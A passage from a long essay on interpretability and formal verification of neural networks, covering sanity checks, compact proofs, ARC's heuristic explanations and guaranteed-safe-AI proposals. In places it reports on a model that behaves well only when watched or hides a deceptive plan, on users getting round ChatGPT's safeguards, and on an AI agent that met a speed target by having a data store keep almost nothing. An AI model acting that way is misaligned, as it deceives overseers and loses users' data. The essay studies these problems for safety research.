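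The results count more heavily against the argument from coincidence. If thousands of incompatible explanations pass the same tests, it isn't surprising when a wrong one passes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do set a stricter standard than these tests, because they require an explanation to predict the activity of every layer, while each of the 85 circuits can ignore much of the network. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter criteria, which would require researchers to account for every part they leave out. No one has yet shown that such criteria would pick out a single explanation that people can read.

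### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Another way to test a method is to apply it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so a method that is supposed to reveal what networks learn should produce a very different result on it than on a trained network.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and watched how the maps changed. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers.

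Two of the methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the output. But guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient method, gave almost the same maps whatever the weights were. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. With some other methods, the numbers behind the map changed a great deal, but a person could still make out the shape of the bird in the photograph. Someone who judged the maps by eye could easily have taken them for explanations of a working network.

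Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defended guided backpropagation by arguing that the choice of images had biased the test. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, the digit is the right thing to highlight, and even a random network may respond mainly to it. So they built tasks in which the right explanation would differ between trained and untrained networks. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one.

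This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but it doesn't help someone looking at a map of an ordinary photograph, where the method may highlight the same object whether or not the network has learned anything about it. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method independent of the model is useless for explaining it. Their main conclusion is that the test is too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones, since both methods they examined passed it on their tasks.

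More recent controls concern sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a language model's activity into readable pieces. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites the model's activity at each word as a sum of a few of them. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary might have 73,728 features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Another language model then reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label for it, such as "legal terminology". Attribution graphs link features of this general kind into an explanation of a single response, with arrows showing how they strengthen or weaken one another on the way to the output. Lindsey and colleagues used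 such a graph to trace Claude's addition, and wrote that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. They scored each feature's label by whether a language model could use it to tell where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. When the researchers fed the model random noise in place of words, the scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method can detect at least some failures.

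The labels for the random models could still be accurate. A random network passes on patterns in its input text, so a feature might respond to one particular word, and a label naming that word would be correct. But the label would describe the text rather than anything the network had learned. The scores did not reflect a difference that Heap and colleagues found between the random and trained models. Features in random models tended to respond to only one or a few words, while features in trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers.

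Heap and colleagues also discuss some contrary evidence. Bricken and others found in 2023 that similar scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and Karvonen and others found that sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer gap in their smallest models. They recommend keeping the scores but always comparing them with scores from a random network.

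Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the features at random. In another, each feature could move away from its random starting direction, but only by up to about 37 degrees. The randomised versions did nearly as well as the fully trained ones:

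| Test | Randomised | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Readability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

An angle of 37 degrees allows a fair amount of learning, so this version was not purely random. But if training had found the model's real concepts, keeping every feature close to a random direction should have reduced performance more than it did.

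Because no one knows what the right features are in real models, Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder reconstructed the data fairly well, accounting for 71% of its variation, but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth type recovered 43%, and nearly all of them when the features were equally common. Even this fourth type, which Heap and colleagues used, produced readable features from random networks, so switching to it does not fully answer the criticism.

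### Full understanding or useful tools

Results like these have sharpened a disagreement about what interpretability is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think an explanation already exists inside the network, and they want researchers to recover it. They see practical benefits, such as debugging models and monitoring them for danger, and they hope people could learn new science from the models. Their project depends on what they call the principle of explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand all, or at least most, of what matters to how a network behaves. They offer no argument for this conjecture, and they acknowledge that models might rely on "alien concepts" that no explanation could make clear to us.

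The alternative is to judge explanations by what people can do with them. Méloux and colleagues describe this as a reasonable response to their results. If several explanations predict a model's behaviour and help people control it, it may not matter which is true. They give the example of an earlier dispute, in which Makelov and others warned in 2023 that when researchers alter a network's activity, they may activate "dormant pathways" that the network doesn't normally use, and so misdescribe how it works. Wu and others replied in 2024 that explanations found with their method still predict behaviour and allow researchers to change it. Both groups could be right, since Makelov's was asking whether the explanation was true and Wu's was asking whether it was useful.

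Usefulness is easier to measure, but sparse autoencoders have not done especially well by this standard either. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which the autoencoders performed poorly on practical tasks. Even success at a task would not show that the explanation behind it is true. The randomised autoencoders were as good as the trained ones at making targeted changes to a model, although their features stayed close to random directions. An engineer could reasonably use either to make such changes, but she should not conclude that she has found the concepts the model uses. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) count practical usefulness as one sign of a good explanation, along with others such as accuracy and simplicity.

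The search for full understanding has to meet the standards of both understanding and relevance, while the practical approach needs only warranted trust for a particular task. Neither is offered as verification, since both rely on experiments with a sample of inputs.

Tests on practical tasks have the same limit as the lender's records, since a tool that reliably catches known kinds of misconduct may miss a new kind. This limit is the best argument for learning how a network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that guaranteeing a critical system is safe may take a very detailed explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering it. So far, though, even the most studied circuit has not supported reliable predictions about new sentences. It was mainly useful for choosing which sentences to try. Researchers can combine the two approaches in this way, using a rough idea of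 the mechanism to identify where a tool might fail and experiments to check whether it does.

A sense of understanding is very weak evidence that an explanation is relevant. Evidence has to be more likely if the explanation is true than if it is false, but people find many explanations equally clear either way. The outline of the bird was visible whether or not the network had learned to recognise birds, and features were about as readable when researchers kept them close to random directions. Méloux and colleagues add that people like a single coherent story and find several unsettling. But a researcher who found only one of the 45,500 readings of the XOR network would have had a clear, coherent account that passed every test, and no reason to feel that anything was missing.

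A reader's ability to predict a network's behavior from an explanation is better evidence than how easy she finds the explanation to follow, provided her predictions can be tested on the network. Wang and colleagues' account implied that adding a second "Mary" would cause the model to make errors and that adding a third "John" would not. They would have found the account just as easy to follow if the model had done the opposite.

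## Proofs about a small transformer built from an understanding of it

Wang and colleagues could test their account of GPT-2 small only on samples of sentences. When a network is small enough, researchers can turn an explanation of it into a proof that covers every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. They measured how much each proof guarantees about the network, how long the proof is and how much of the network it leaves unexplained. With these measurements, we can compare verifying, understanding and relevance in a single case.

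### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers from different random starting weights, each with a single layer and a single attention head. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as 9, 40, 41 and 23, and should output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to try them all. On average, the networks get 99.92% of them right.

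The researchers explained one network in detail and then measured the others to confirm that they work the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number gets by about 3.4. In the example, 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets about 23%, while 9 and 23 get almost none, so the head mostly copies 41.

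The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the calculation that lets attention depend on position, accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of inputs.

A reader who understands this can apply it to new cases. She could predict that reordering the numbers will rarely change the answer, and that the network is more likely to get 3, 5, 2, 4 wrong than 43, 45, 42, 44.

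### Turning the explanation into a proof

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a percentage from a network's weights. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the percentage is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network therefore proves a minimum accuracy for it, called a bound. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

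The simplest program runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 140 trillion operations. At the other extreme, a program that always prints 0% as a lower bound on accuracy is very short and always correct.

Gross and colleagues used their explanation to write programs between these extremes. Their "cubic" proof relies on an attention head taking a weighted average. Suppose the input is 10, 25, 50, 30. Roughly speaking, a mixture of 10s and 25s can't move the network away from answering 50 more than the worse of the two would alone. So the program only has to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ of these, or about 262,000. The program also assumes the worst order instead of checking every one, which weakens the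 result only slightly because order hardly matters.

The "sub-cubic" proofs go further and check only pairs of numbers. The explanation implies that numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the program can treat each of them as if it were the most harmful one.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy certified | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
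| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to read off the network after accepting the structure the proof uses. For brute force the count is 2³⁰, because the network gives 64 scores, one per possible answer, for each of 2²⁴ inputs. Across the 102 kinds of proof Gross and colleagues tried, shorter ones tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They conclude that short proofs seem both to require understanding and to provide it.

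This measures how much structure a proof uses, not how much a person understands. Someone can understand that the head favours large numbers and copies them, yet be unable to follow any of the algebra in the sub-cubic proof. The brute-force proof is the clearest case of verifying without understanding, because it gives the strongest guarantee without explaining anything about how the model works.

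All these proofs apply to the real network because the program works from its actual weights. They hold even if the explanation is wrong, though the program would then certify a lower accuracy. The guarantee covers only average accuracy when all inputs are equally likely. It doesn't identify which answers are wrong, and someone who used the network mostly on small numbers would need a different bound. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends to other mixes of inputs and to anything else about performance that people can specify precisely.

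### Why shorter proofs certify less

A proof has to assume that the parts of the network it doesn't explain take whatever values would reduce accuracy the most. It can't replace them with averages, as Wang and colleagues did when they tested their circuit, because those parts might do something unusual on some input. If the program can't show that the network's answer is correct, it counts the answer as wrong, even when the network would get it right. A network with a bound of 70% may therefore make mistakes less than 30% of the time.

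Some of the loss comes from computing the worst case of each part of a sum separately. Suppose the right answer's lead over its rivals is the sum of two parts, which are 10 and 0 if the largest number is odd, and 0 and 10 if it is even. The lead is always 10, but a program that finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 + 0, as if the number were odd and even at once. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the predictable share of one part into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof certifies only 34.9%, although the explanation is the same and the proof is about as long. In another case, a cruder estimate of one leftover error lowered the bound from 63.3% to 0.0003%.

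The tightness of a bound thus depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof, so it is an imperfect score for an explanation, though it carries some information. Among proofs of the same kind, Gross and colleagues got tighter bounds for networks that fitted their account of attention more closely. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

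The most serious obstacle is what the researchers call compounding structureless noise. The network computes attention by multiplying several matrices, or grids of weights. The product is almost entirely a single pattern, "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 600 times as strong as the next one. Ignoring everything else in the product causes only a small error. But calculating the product takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried simplifying each matrix before multiplying. They then had to assume that the small errors in the separate matrices combine in the worst possible way. This made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, too large for the proof to guarantee anything useful.

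Simple addition shows the same effect. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 10. Someone who can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why errors in a network cancel, in which case better interpretability would not solve the problem.

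They are otherwise cautious about their results. They studied one-layer networks on a toy task, could not shorten the copying part of the proof by much, and say the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Rival explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Compact proofs have been more informative in a case where researchers disagreed. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call such a collection of operations a group. Researchers trained small networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that combines them, then published conflicting accounts of how the networks do it.

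In 2023 Chughtai and others proposed that the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and looks for the shuffle that matches the result. According to *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), each neuron in the same kind of network instead sorts shuffles into classes called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the second card to fourth place. Together, the neurons rule out classes that the answer can't belong to. The paper reports a complete reverse engineering of the network, but also says that even in this simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

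Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. In networks trained on four cards, the weights contain four vectors pointing to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle moves the corners around as it moves the cards. Five cards need a similar shape in four dimensions. This structure helps reconcile the two accounts, because a matrix can describe how a shuffle moves the corners, and the shuffles that move a given corner to the same place form a coset.

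To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Work out how far the right answer is ahead of its nearest rival in the idealised network.
3. Work out how much the real network could differ from the idealised one.
4. Count the pairs of shuffles for which the lead is larger than the difference.

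If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must get the answer right. If it can reduce the lead by as much as 6, the proof counts the pair as a failure. Because of the symmetry in the new account, running the idealised network once gives the lead for all 14,400 pairs.

The coset account certified 0% for all 100 networks they trained. The new account certified 50.4% on average, and took 0.75 seconds compared with 2.2 for brute force. The proof certified nearly 100% for about half the networks (at least 95% for 45 of them) and 0% for most of the others. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of those networks did depart from their account, for example by lacking some of the pairs of vectors it requires. The earlier descriptions of individual neurons fitted all 100 networks,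 so researchers who checked only those descriptions would not have noticed the difference.

A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because it is hard to prove one if the network works some other way. A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The coset account correctly describes features of the neurons but leaves open how the neurons combine, and the proof had to assume the worst case for everything the account left open. Wu and colleagues also wrote the proof for this rival account themselves, and they say that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

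Experiments on the network's internal activity had the opposite weakness. The coset paper had supported its account by altering that activity and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on a network that could not have been using the coset method and got results in the same direction. A successful experiment of this kind therefore supports an explanation less than it seems to, though a failed one can still count heavily against it.

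### Explanations that are not proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) funded Gross and colleagues' project and concluded from it that guarantees of this kind are unworkable for large networks. The reason, according to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), is that a proof must allow for every possible interaction between a network's parts, including those that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question.

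It is hard to prove that something has no hidden structure. For example, no one has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. But no one has found a pattern in the digits, so a tenth is the natural estimate. ARC wants to reason about networks the same way. It calls the result a heuristic explanation, a best estimate that accounts for all the structure anyone has pointed out and assumes there is no more. If someone later finds more structure, the estimate changes. ARC hopes to make such estimates robust by searching thoroughly for structure.

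Gabriel Wu, a visitor to ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the networks that find the largest of four numbers. It broadly follows the cubic proof but estimates the leftover errors instead of using their worst-case values. Its estimates of the networks' accuracy were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were.

Heuristic explanations gain this accuracy by giving up verification. A proof that relies on a bad explanation certifies less than it could have, but a heuristic estimate that overlooks some structure can be too high or too low, with no sign of the error in the calculation.

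### Counting the surprise that remains

ARC's way of measuring how good an explanation is, called surprise accounting, asks how surprising a fact still is once we have the explanation. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land heads. Ten heads in a row would be 10 bits. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

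The first part counts how often something in the explanation worked out for no apparent reason, the kind of step that troubles readers of Zagier's proof.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each process all the inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 input combinations.

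| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin toss. An OR gate outputs "true" unless both inputs are false, so with random inputs it does so three-quarters of the time. Specifying that the final gate is OR rather than AND takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits.

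The next pattern concerns 15 matching pairs of places where a NOT gate could be. In the first layer, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate, and in later layers either both do or neither does. Including this pattern adds 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves of the circuit slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of "true" from 75% to 78.125%. This saves barely more bits than it adds, so the total hardly changes.

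The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The seven such pairs add 7 bits. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half, because "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One half must therefore output "true", so the final OR gate always outputs "true" and no surprise remains.

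The finished explanation is also a proof and is easy to understand, but ARC doesn't expect this of explanations in general. If the circuit had computed a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input, the best explanation might be to treat its output as random.

### Estimates that beat sampling

ARC's later *Competing with sampling* (2025) has the more practical aim of estimating a network's average behavior at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that this is always possible given a suitable explanation, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle.

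The main motive is concern about rare, catastrophic behaviour. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ tries to find a case. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million tries in total, and multiply the results.

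ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred test inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method would count those hundred outputs but leave its estimate for all other inputs at 0, unless someone could explain why the network outputs 1. This makes sense for a network that might behave well only when it is being watched, though it seems perverse for ordinary networks.

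In 2025 ARC reported methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues then published a full result for random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each unit's output, how much it varies and how the outputs vary together, without running any inputs through the network. For example, a common type of unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the average output can be calculated without sampling and is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. More detailed versions of the method also track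 how far the outputs depart from a bell curve.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that, when the number of layers is fixed and the required accuracy is high enough, the method's advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers only some types of unit, but experiments with the common type agreed with it. In networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling using the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

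The method did especially well on rare events. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error was still under 30% for events a hundred times rarer. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes research from before the team moved to these simpler networks, in which methods that use the model's internals also beat naive sampling.

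### Whether an explanation for machines is understanding

ARC does not claim that people will understand these explanations. *Competing with sampling* calls the goal "a non-human understanding". The explanation might be as large and incomprehensible as the network, because it is meant for a program, which would use it to make estimates. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes the approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

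Philosophers who tie understanding to abilities have some reason to accept ARC's use of the word. In ARC's first version of the matching sampling principle, the explanation could simply contain the right answer and the program could print it. ARC closed this loophole by requiring good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, much as an examiner varies the questions for a student who might have memorised the answer. A program that meets this requirement can predict the network's behaviour in new cases.

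But the person who reads the program's estimate gains none of these abilities. If the program estimates a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, a safety engineer can't say why the chance is so low, or which change to the network would raise it, without running the program again, so she is relying on its testimony. The program relies on testimony too, because ARC doesn't require it to be able to check the explanation. If training happened to select a network with unusual behaviour that has no deeper cause, the explanation can only include this as an unsupported claim, which the program has to accept unchecked. The guarantee ARC hopes for would hold on average over many training runs, and the engineer's trust in any single estimate would rest on that.

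Such an explanation therefore seems able to give the engineer warranted trust without understanding. That may be all she needs to decide whether to release a system, but it would not help a scientist who hoped to learn something from the network.

ARC's standard can also exclude what most people would call understanding. *AlgZoo* describes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One with 432 weights gets 95.3% right. Researchers worked out roughly what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute. For example, one keeps track of the largest number so far, and others do the same while leaving out a recent number. The researchers used this idea to design a network by hand that gets 99% right. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in their design, and they couldn't use what they knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.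 ARC therefore counts the explanation as incomplete. It is uncertain how much of the researchers' understanding of the network they designed applies to the trained one.

### How far the results reach

ARC considers a network fully understood when no more bits of surprise remain than the bits of selection that went into training it. By this standard, ARC is fairly confident that it understands a network with 10 weights, for which it counted about 40 bits. It says it "more-or-less" understands one with 32 weights, and it has not managed to understand the one with 432. Leading language models have billions of weights or more.

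Proofs have not progressed much further. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have obtained useful bounds for networks that do modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used for hours on a clock. The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is that people have had to write each one by hand. The paper suggests deriving proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but this remains a proposal. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives a narrower guarantee, that findings about attention on one input also hold for inputs close to it. Its multi-layer test used an artificial transformer with up to four layers.

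Depth and training are the main difficulties for ARC's estimates. ARC's existing method breaks down as networks get deeper, so in 2026 it announced a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the method for random networks with eight hidden layers. Trained networks are harder still, because training creates structure that an estimate has to take into account. ARC plans to record this structure as it forms during training. Michael Winer of ARC said in 2026 that the organisation did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

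Recording the right structure may also be difficult. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi points out that a model's hidden plan to deceive people might contribute nothing to its performance in training. An explanation would have to include that plan while leaving out many other details that don't affect performance, and he could not see how to achieve this. ARC replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer answers to most of his questions.

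Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he can test how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem but can't predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of such behaviour exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is not much harder than training the model. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can do the research themselves. If the approach fails, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

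## Formal safety guarantees for AI systems

The proofs about small transformers cover only the network's outputs. When an AI system drives a vehicle or helps run a power grid, people want to know what its outputs will lead to. Proving this requires a mathematical description of the world outside the network.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that developers should have to provide guarantees of this kind for AI systems that could do serious harm. They think tests can't give enough assurance, because conditions change after the tests and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

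### What the guarantee covers

The proposal has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions can affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The best evidence is a proof that covers every course of events the world model allows. If no one can find a proof, the verifier might provide an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation.

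Such a proof shows that the real system will meet the specification if the world model allows for everything that can really happen. If the specification also captures what people mean by safety, the system will be safe. The proof establishes neither condition. Engineers use "verification" for the question "did I build the system right?" and "validation" for "did I build the right system?", as *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains. It describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that the methods of 2025 could not give strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems.

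### A robot that slows down near people

Suppose a warehouse robot has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second. The specification is that it never moves faster than 0.5 metres per second while a person is within 2 metres. Its controller follows one rule: if the scanner detects a person within 6 metres, brake to 0.5 metres per second and stay there until the area is clear. The world model assumes that the robot starts in a clear area and that

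- the scanner detects anyone who comes within 6 metres, in at most a tenth of a second,
- nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second, and
- the brakes take at least 1 metre per second off the robot's speed every second.

In the worst case, a person walks straight towards the robot. The robot travels 0.15 metres before it reacts and another metre during the second it takes to slow down. The person covers 2.2 metres in the same 1.1 seconds. Together they close 3.35 of the 6 metres between them, so they are still 2.65 metres apart when the robot reaches its lower speed. The robot therefore meets the specification in this world model.

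The proof doesn't depend on predicting where the person will go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating people this way, by allowing for a whole range of behaviour, because an accurate model of a human being would be too complicated for anyone to understand. But each premise could still be false of the real robot:

| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects everyone within 6 metres. | Someone steps out from behind a shelf a metre away. |
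| Nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. | Someone runs at 4 metres per second and is 0.45 metres away when the robot has finally slowed down. |
| The brakes are strong enough. | On a wet floor they work half as well, and a person could reach the robot before it has slowed down. |
| The robot runs the controller in the proof. | A technician has installed an update. |
| The specification captures safety near people. | The robot's wheels keep to the limit while its arm swings at 3 metres per second. |

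In the last case the theorem is true of the real robot and the robot meets its specification, but it can still injure someone.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system will meet its specification for n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that takes ten steps a second takes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee for the shift is only about 75%, even if the proof is correct. A guarantee of 99.9% would require an ε of about one in 290 million. Someone has to estimate ε from experience with floors, scanners and people, because the proof doesn't establish it.

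### Can anyone prove a physical machine correct?

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no proof can guarantee what a program will do on a physical machine. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from axioms. The axioms for an abstract machine are true by definition, so we can prove what a program will do on it. A physical computer follows the same axioms only if its circuits work as designed, which we can learn only by observation. Any claim about what the program will do when it runs is therefore partly a claim about physics, and it can be false even if the proof is correct.

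Many computer scientists were furious. Ten of them accused Fetzer in a joint letter of distorting the aims of program verification, since specialists already knew that their proofs did not cover broken hardware. The logician Jon Barwise was more sympathetic. He accepted Fetzer's main point, that the proofs concern mathematical models of computers, but pointed out that this is true of all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will bear a load is also working with a model. Uncertainty about the model gives her a reason to test the materials, but she still needs the calculation.

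Another response is to extend the proofs from the program to the operating system and the processor. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a plan to build systems from sensors, memory and processors that each have their own proof, and even from world models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. This would leave fewer unproved assumptions but would not remove them all. Attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware. Even complete knowledge of physics would not be enough to show whether a molecule is poisonous, since that depends on facts about human cells.

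The best evidence for verified software comes from experience, as Fetzer's argument implies it must. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, describes an American military project in which verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real machines. One was a helicopter that could carry a crew.

Tymoczko had made a similar point about computers and the four-colour theorem, but hardware faults matter more here. A fault during the checking of a theorem doesn't affect the theorem, and people can repeat the check on another computer, whereas a fault in the robot's computer may cause the robot to hit someone.

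### Networks that were robust only in exact arithmetic

A neural network that classifies images is robust around an image if no sufficiently small change to the pixels alters its answer. Some verifiers can prove robustness from the network's weights. Many of them model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of almost every operation.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can be wrong about a network as it actually runs, because networks often use numbers with only about seven significant digits. At that precision, 100,000,000 + 1 is rounded to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0 instead of 1. If a network computed an application's score this way and approved scores above 0.5, the proof would show that it approves the application, but it would reject it when run.

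In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that real networks can fail in this way. They used networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs, and a verifier that was supposed to find any violation that existed. They adjusted the brightness of an image until, according to the verifier, the network was only just robust around it. Then they searched near the boundary for an altered image on which rounding errors would change the network's answer. They found images that the network misclassified when run, even though the images were inside the range that the verifier had certified as safe.

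Rounding errors are usually tiny, so this kind of attack works only in cases very close to the boundary. A verifier can allow for rounding, though this makes it slower or less precise. To do so, it must account for the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can differ between machines. In the example above, subtracting the 100,000,000 before adding the 1 gives the exact answer.

### Gaps that no one can prove closed

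Rounding is a mismatch that researchers know how to describe. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that no one can generally prove that all mismatches are gone in an open and changing world. Their "requirement gap" is the difference between what people want and what they have written down, and their "model gap" is the difference between assumed and real conditions.

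In one of their examples, an AI agent was asked to speed up a program that stores data. It made the program about six times as fast by having it store almost nothing. The test data followed a predictable pattern, so the program could recreate the data instead of retrieving them. No one had thought to write down that a data store must keep whatever its users give it. A proof that the program met the written requirements under the test conditions would have been correct, even though the program would lose real users' data, which don't follow the pattern.

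Proving that a model leaves out nothing important would require comparing it with a complete description of the world, which would itself be another model. Krentsel and colleagues credit this argument to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. In 1985 Smith gave the example of an American early-warning station in Greenland, which in 1960 reported a Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. Requirements have a similar problem, since people often discover what they want only when a system does something else.

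Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions for narrow questions. For example, suppose a circuit adds two whole numbers from 0 to 255 and subtracts 256 if the total exceeds 255, so that 200 + 100 gives 44. If only this arithmetic matters, and the circuit follows the rules of logic exactly, both gaps can be closed. Questions about heat, power or faults would open them again. The exception therefore sets aside the physical questions that Fetzer raised.

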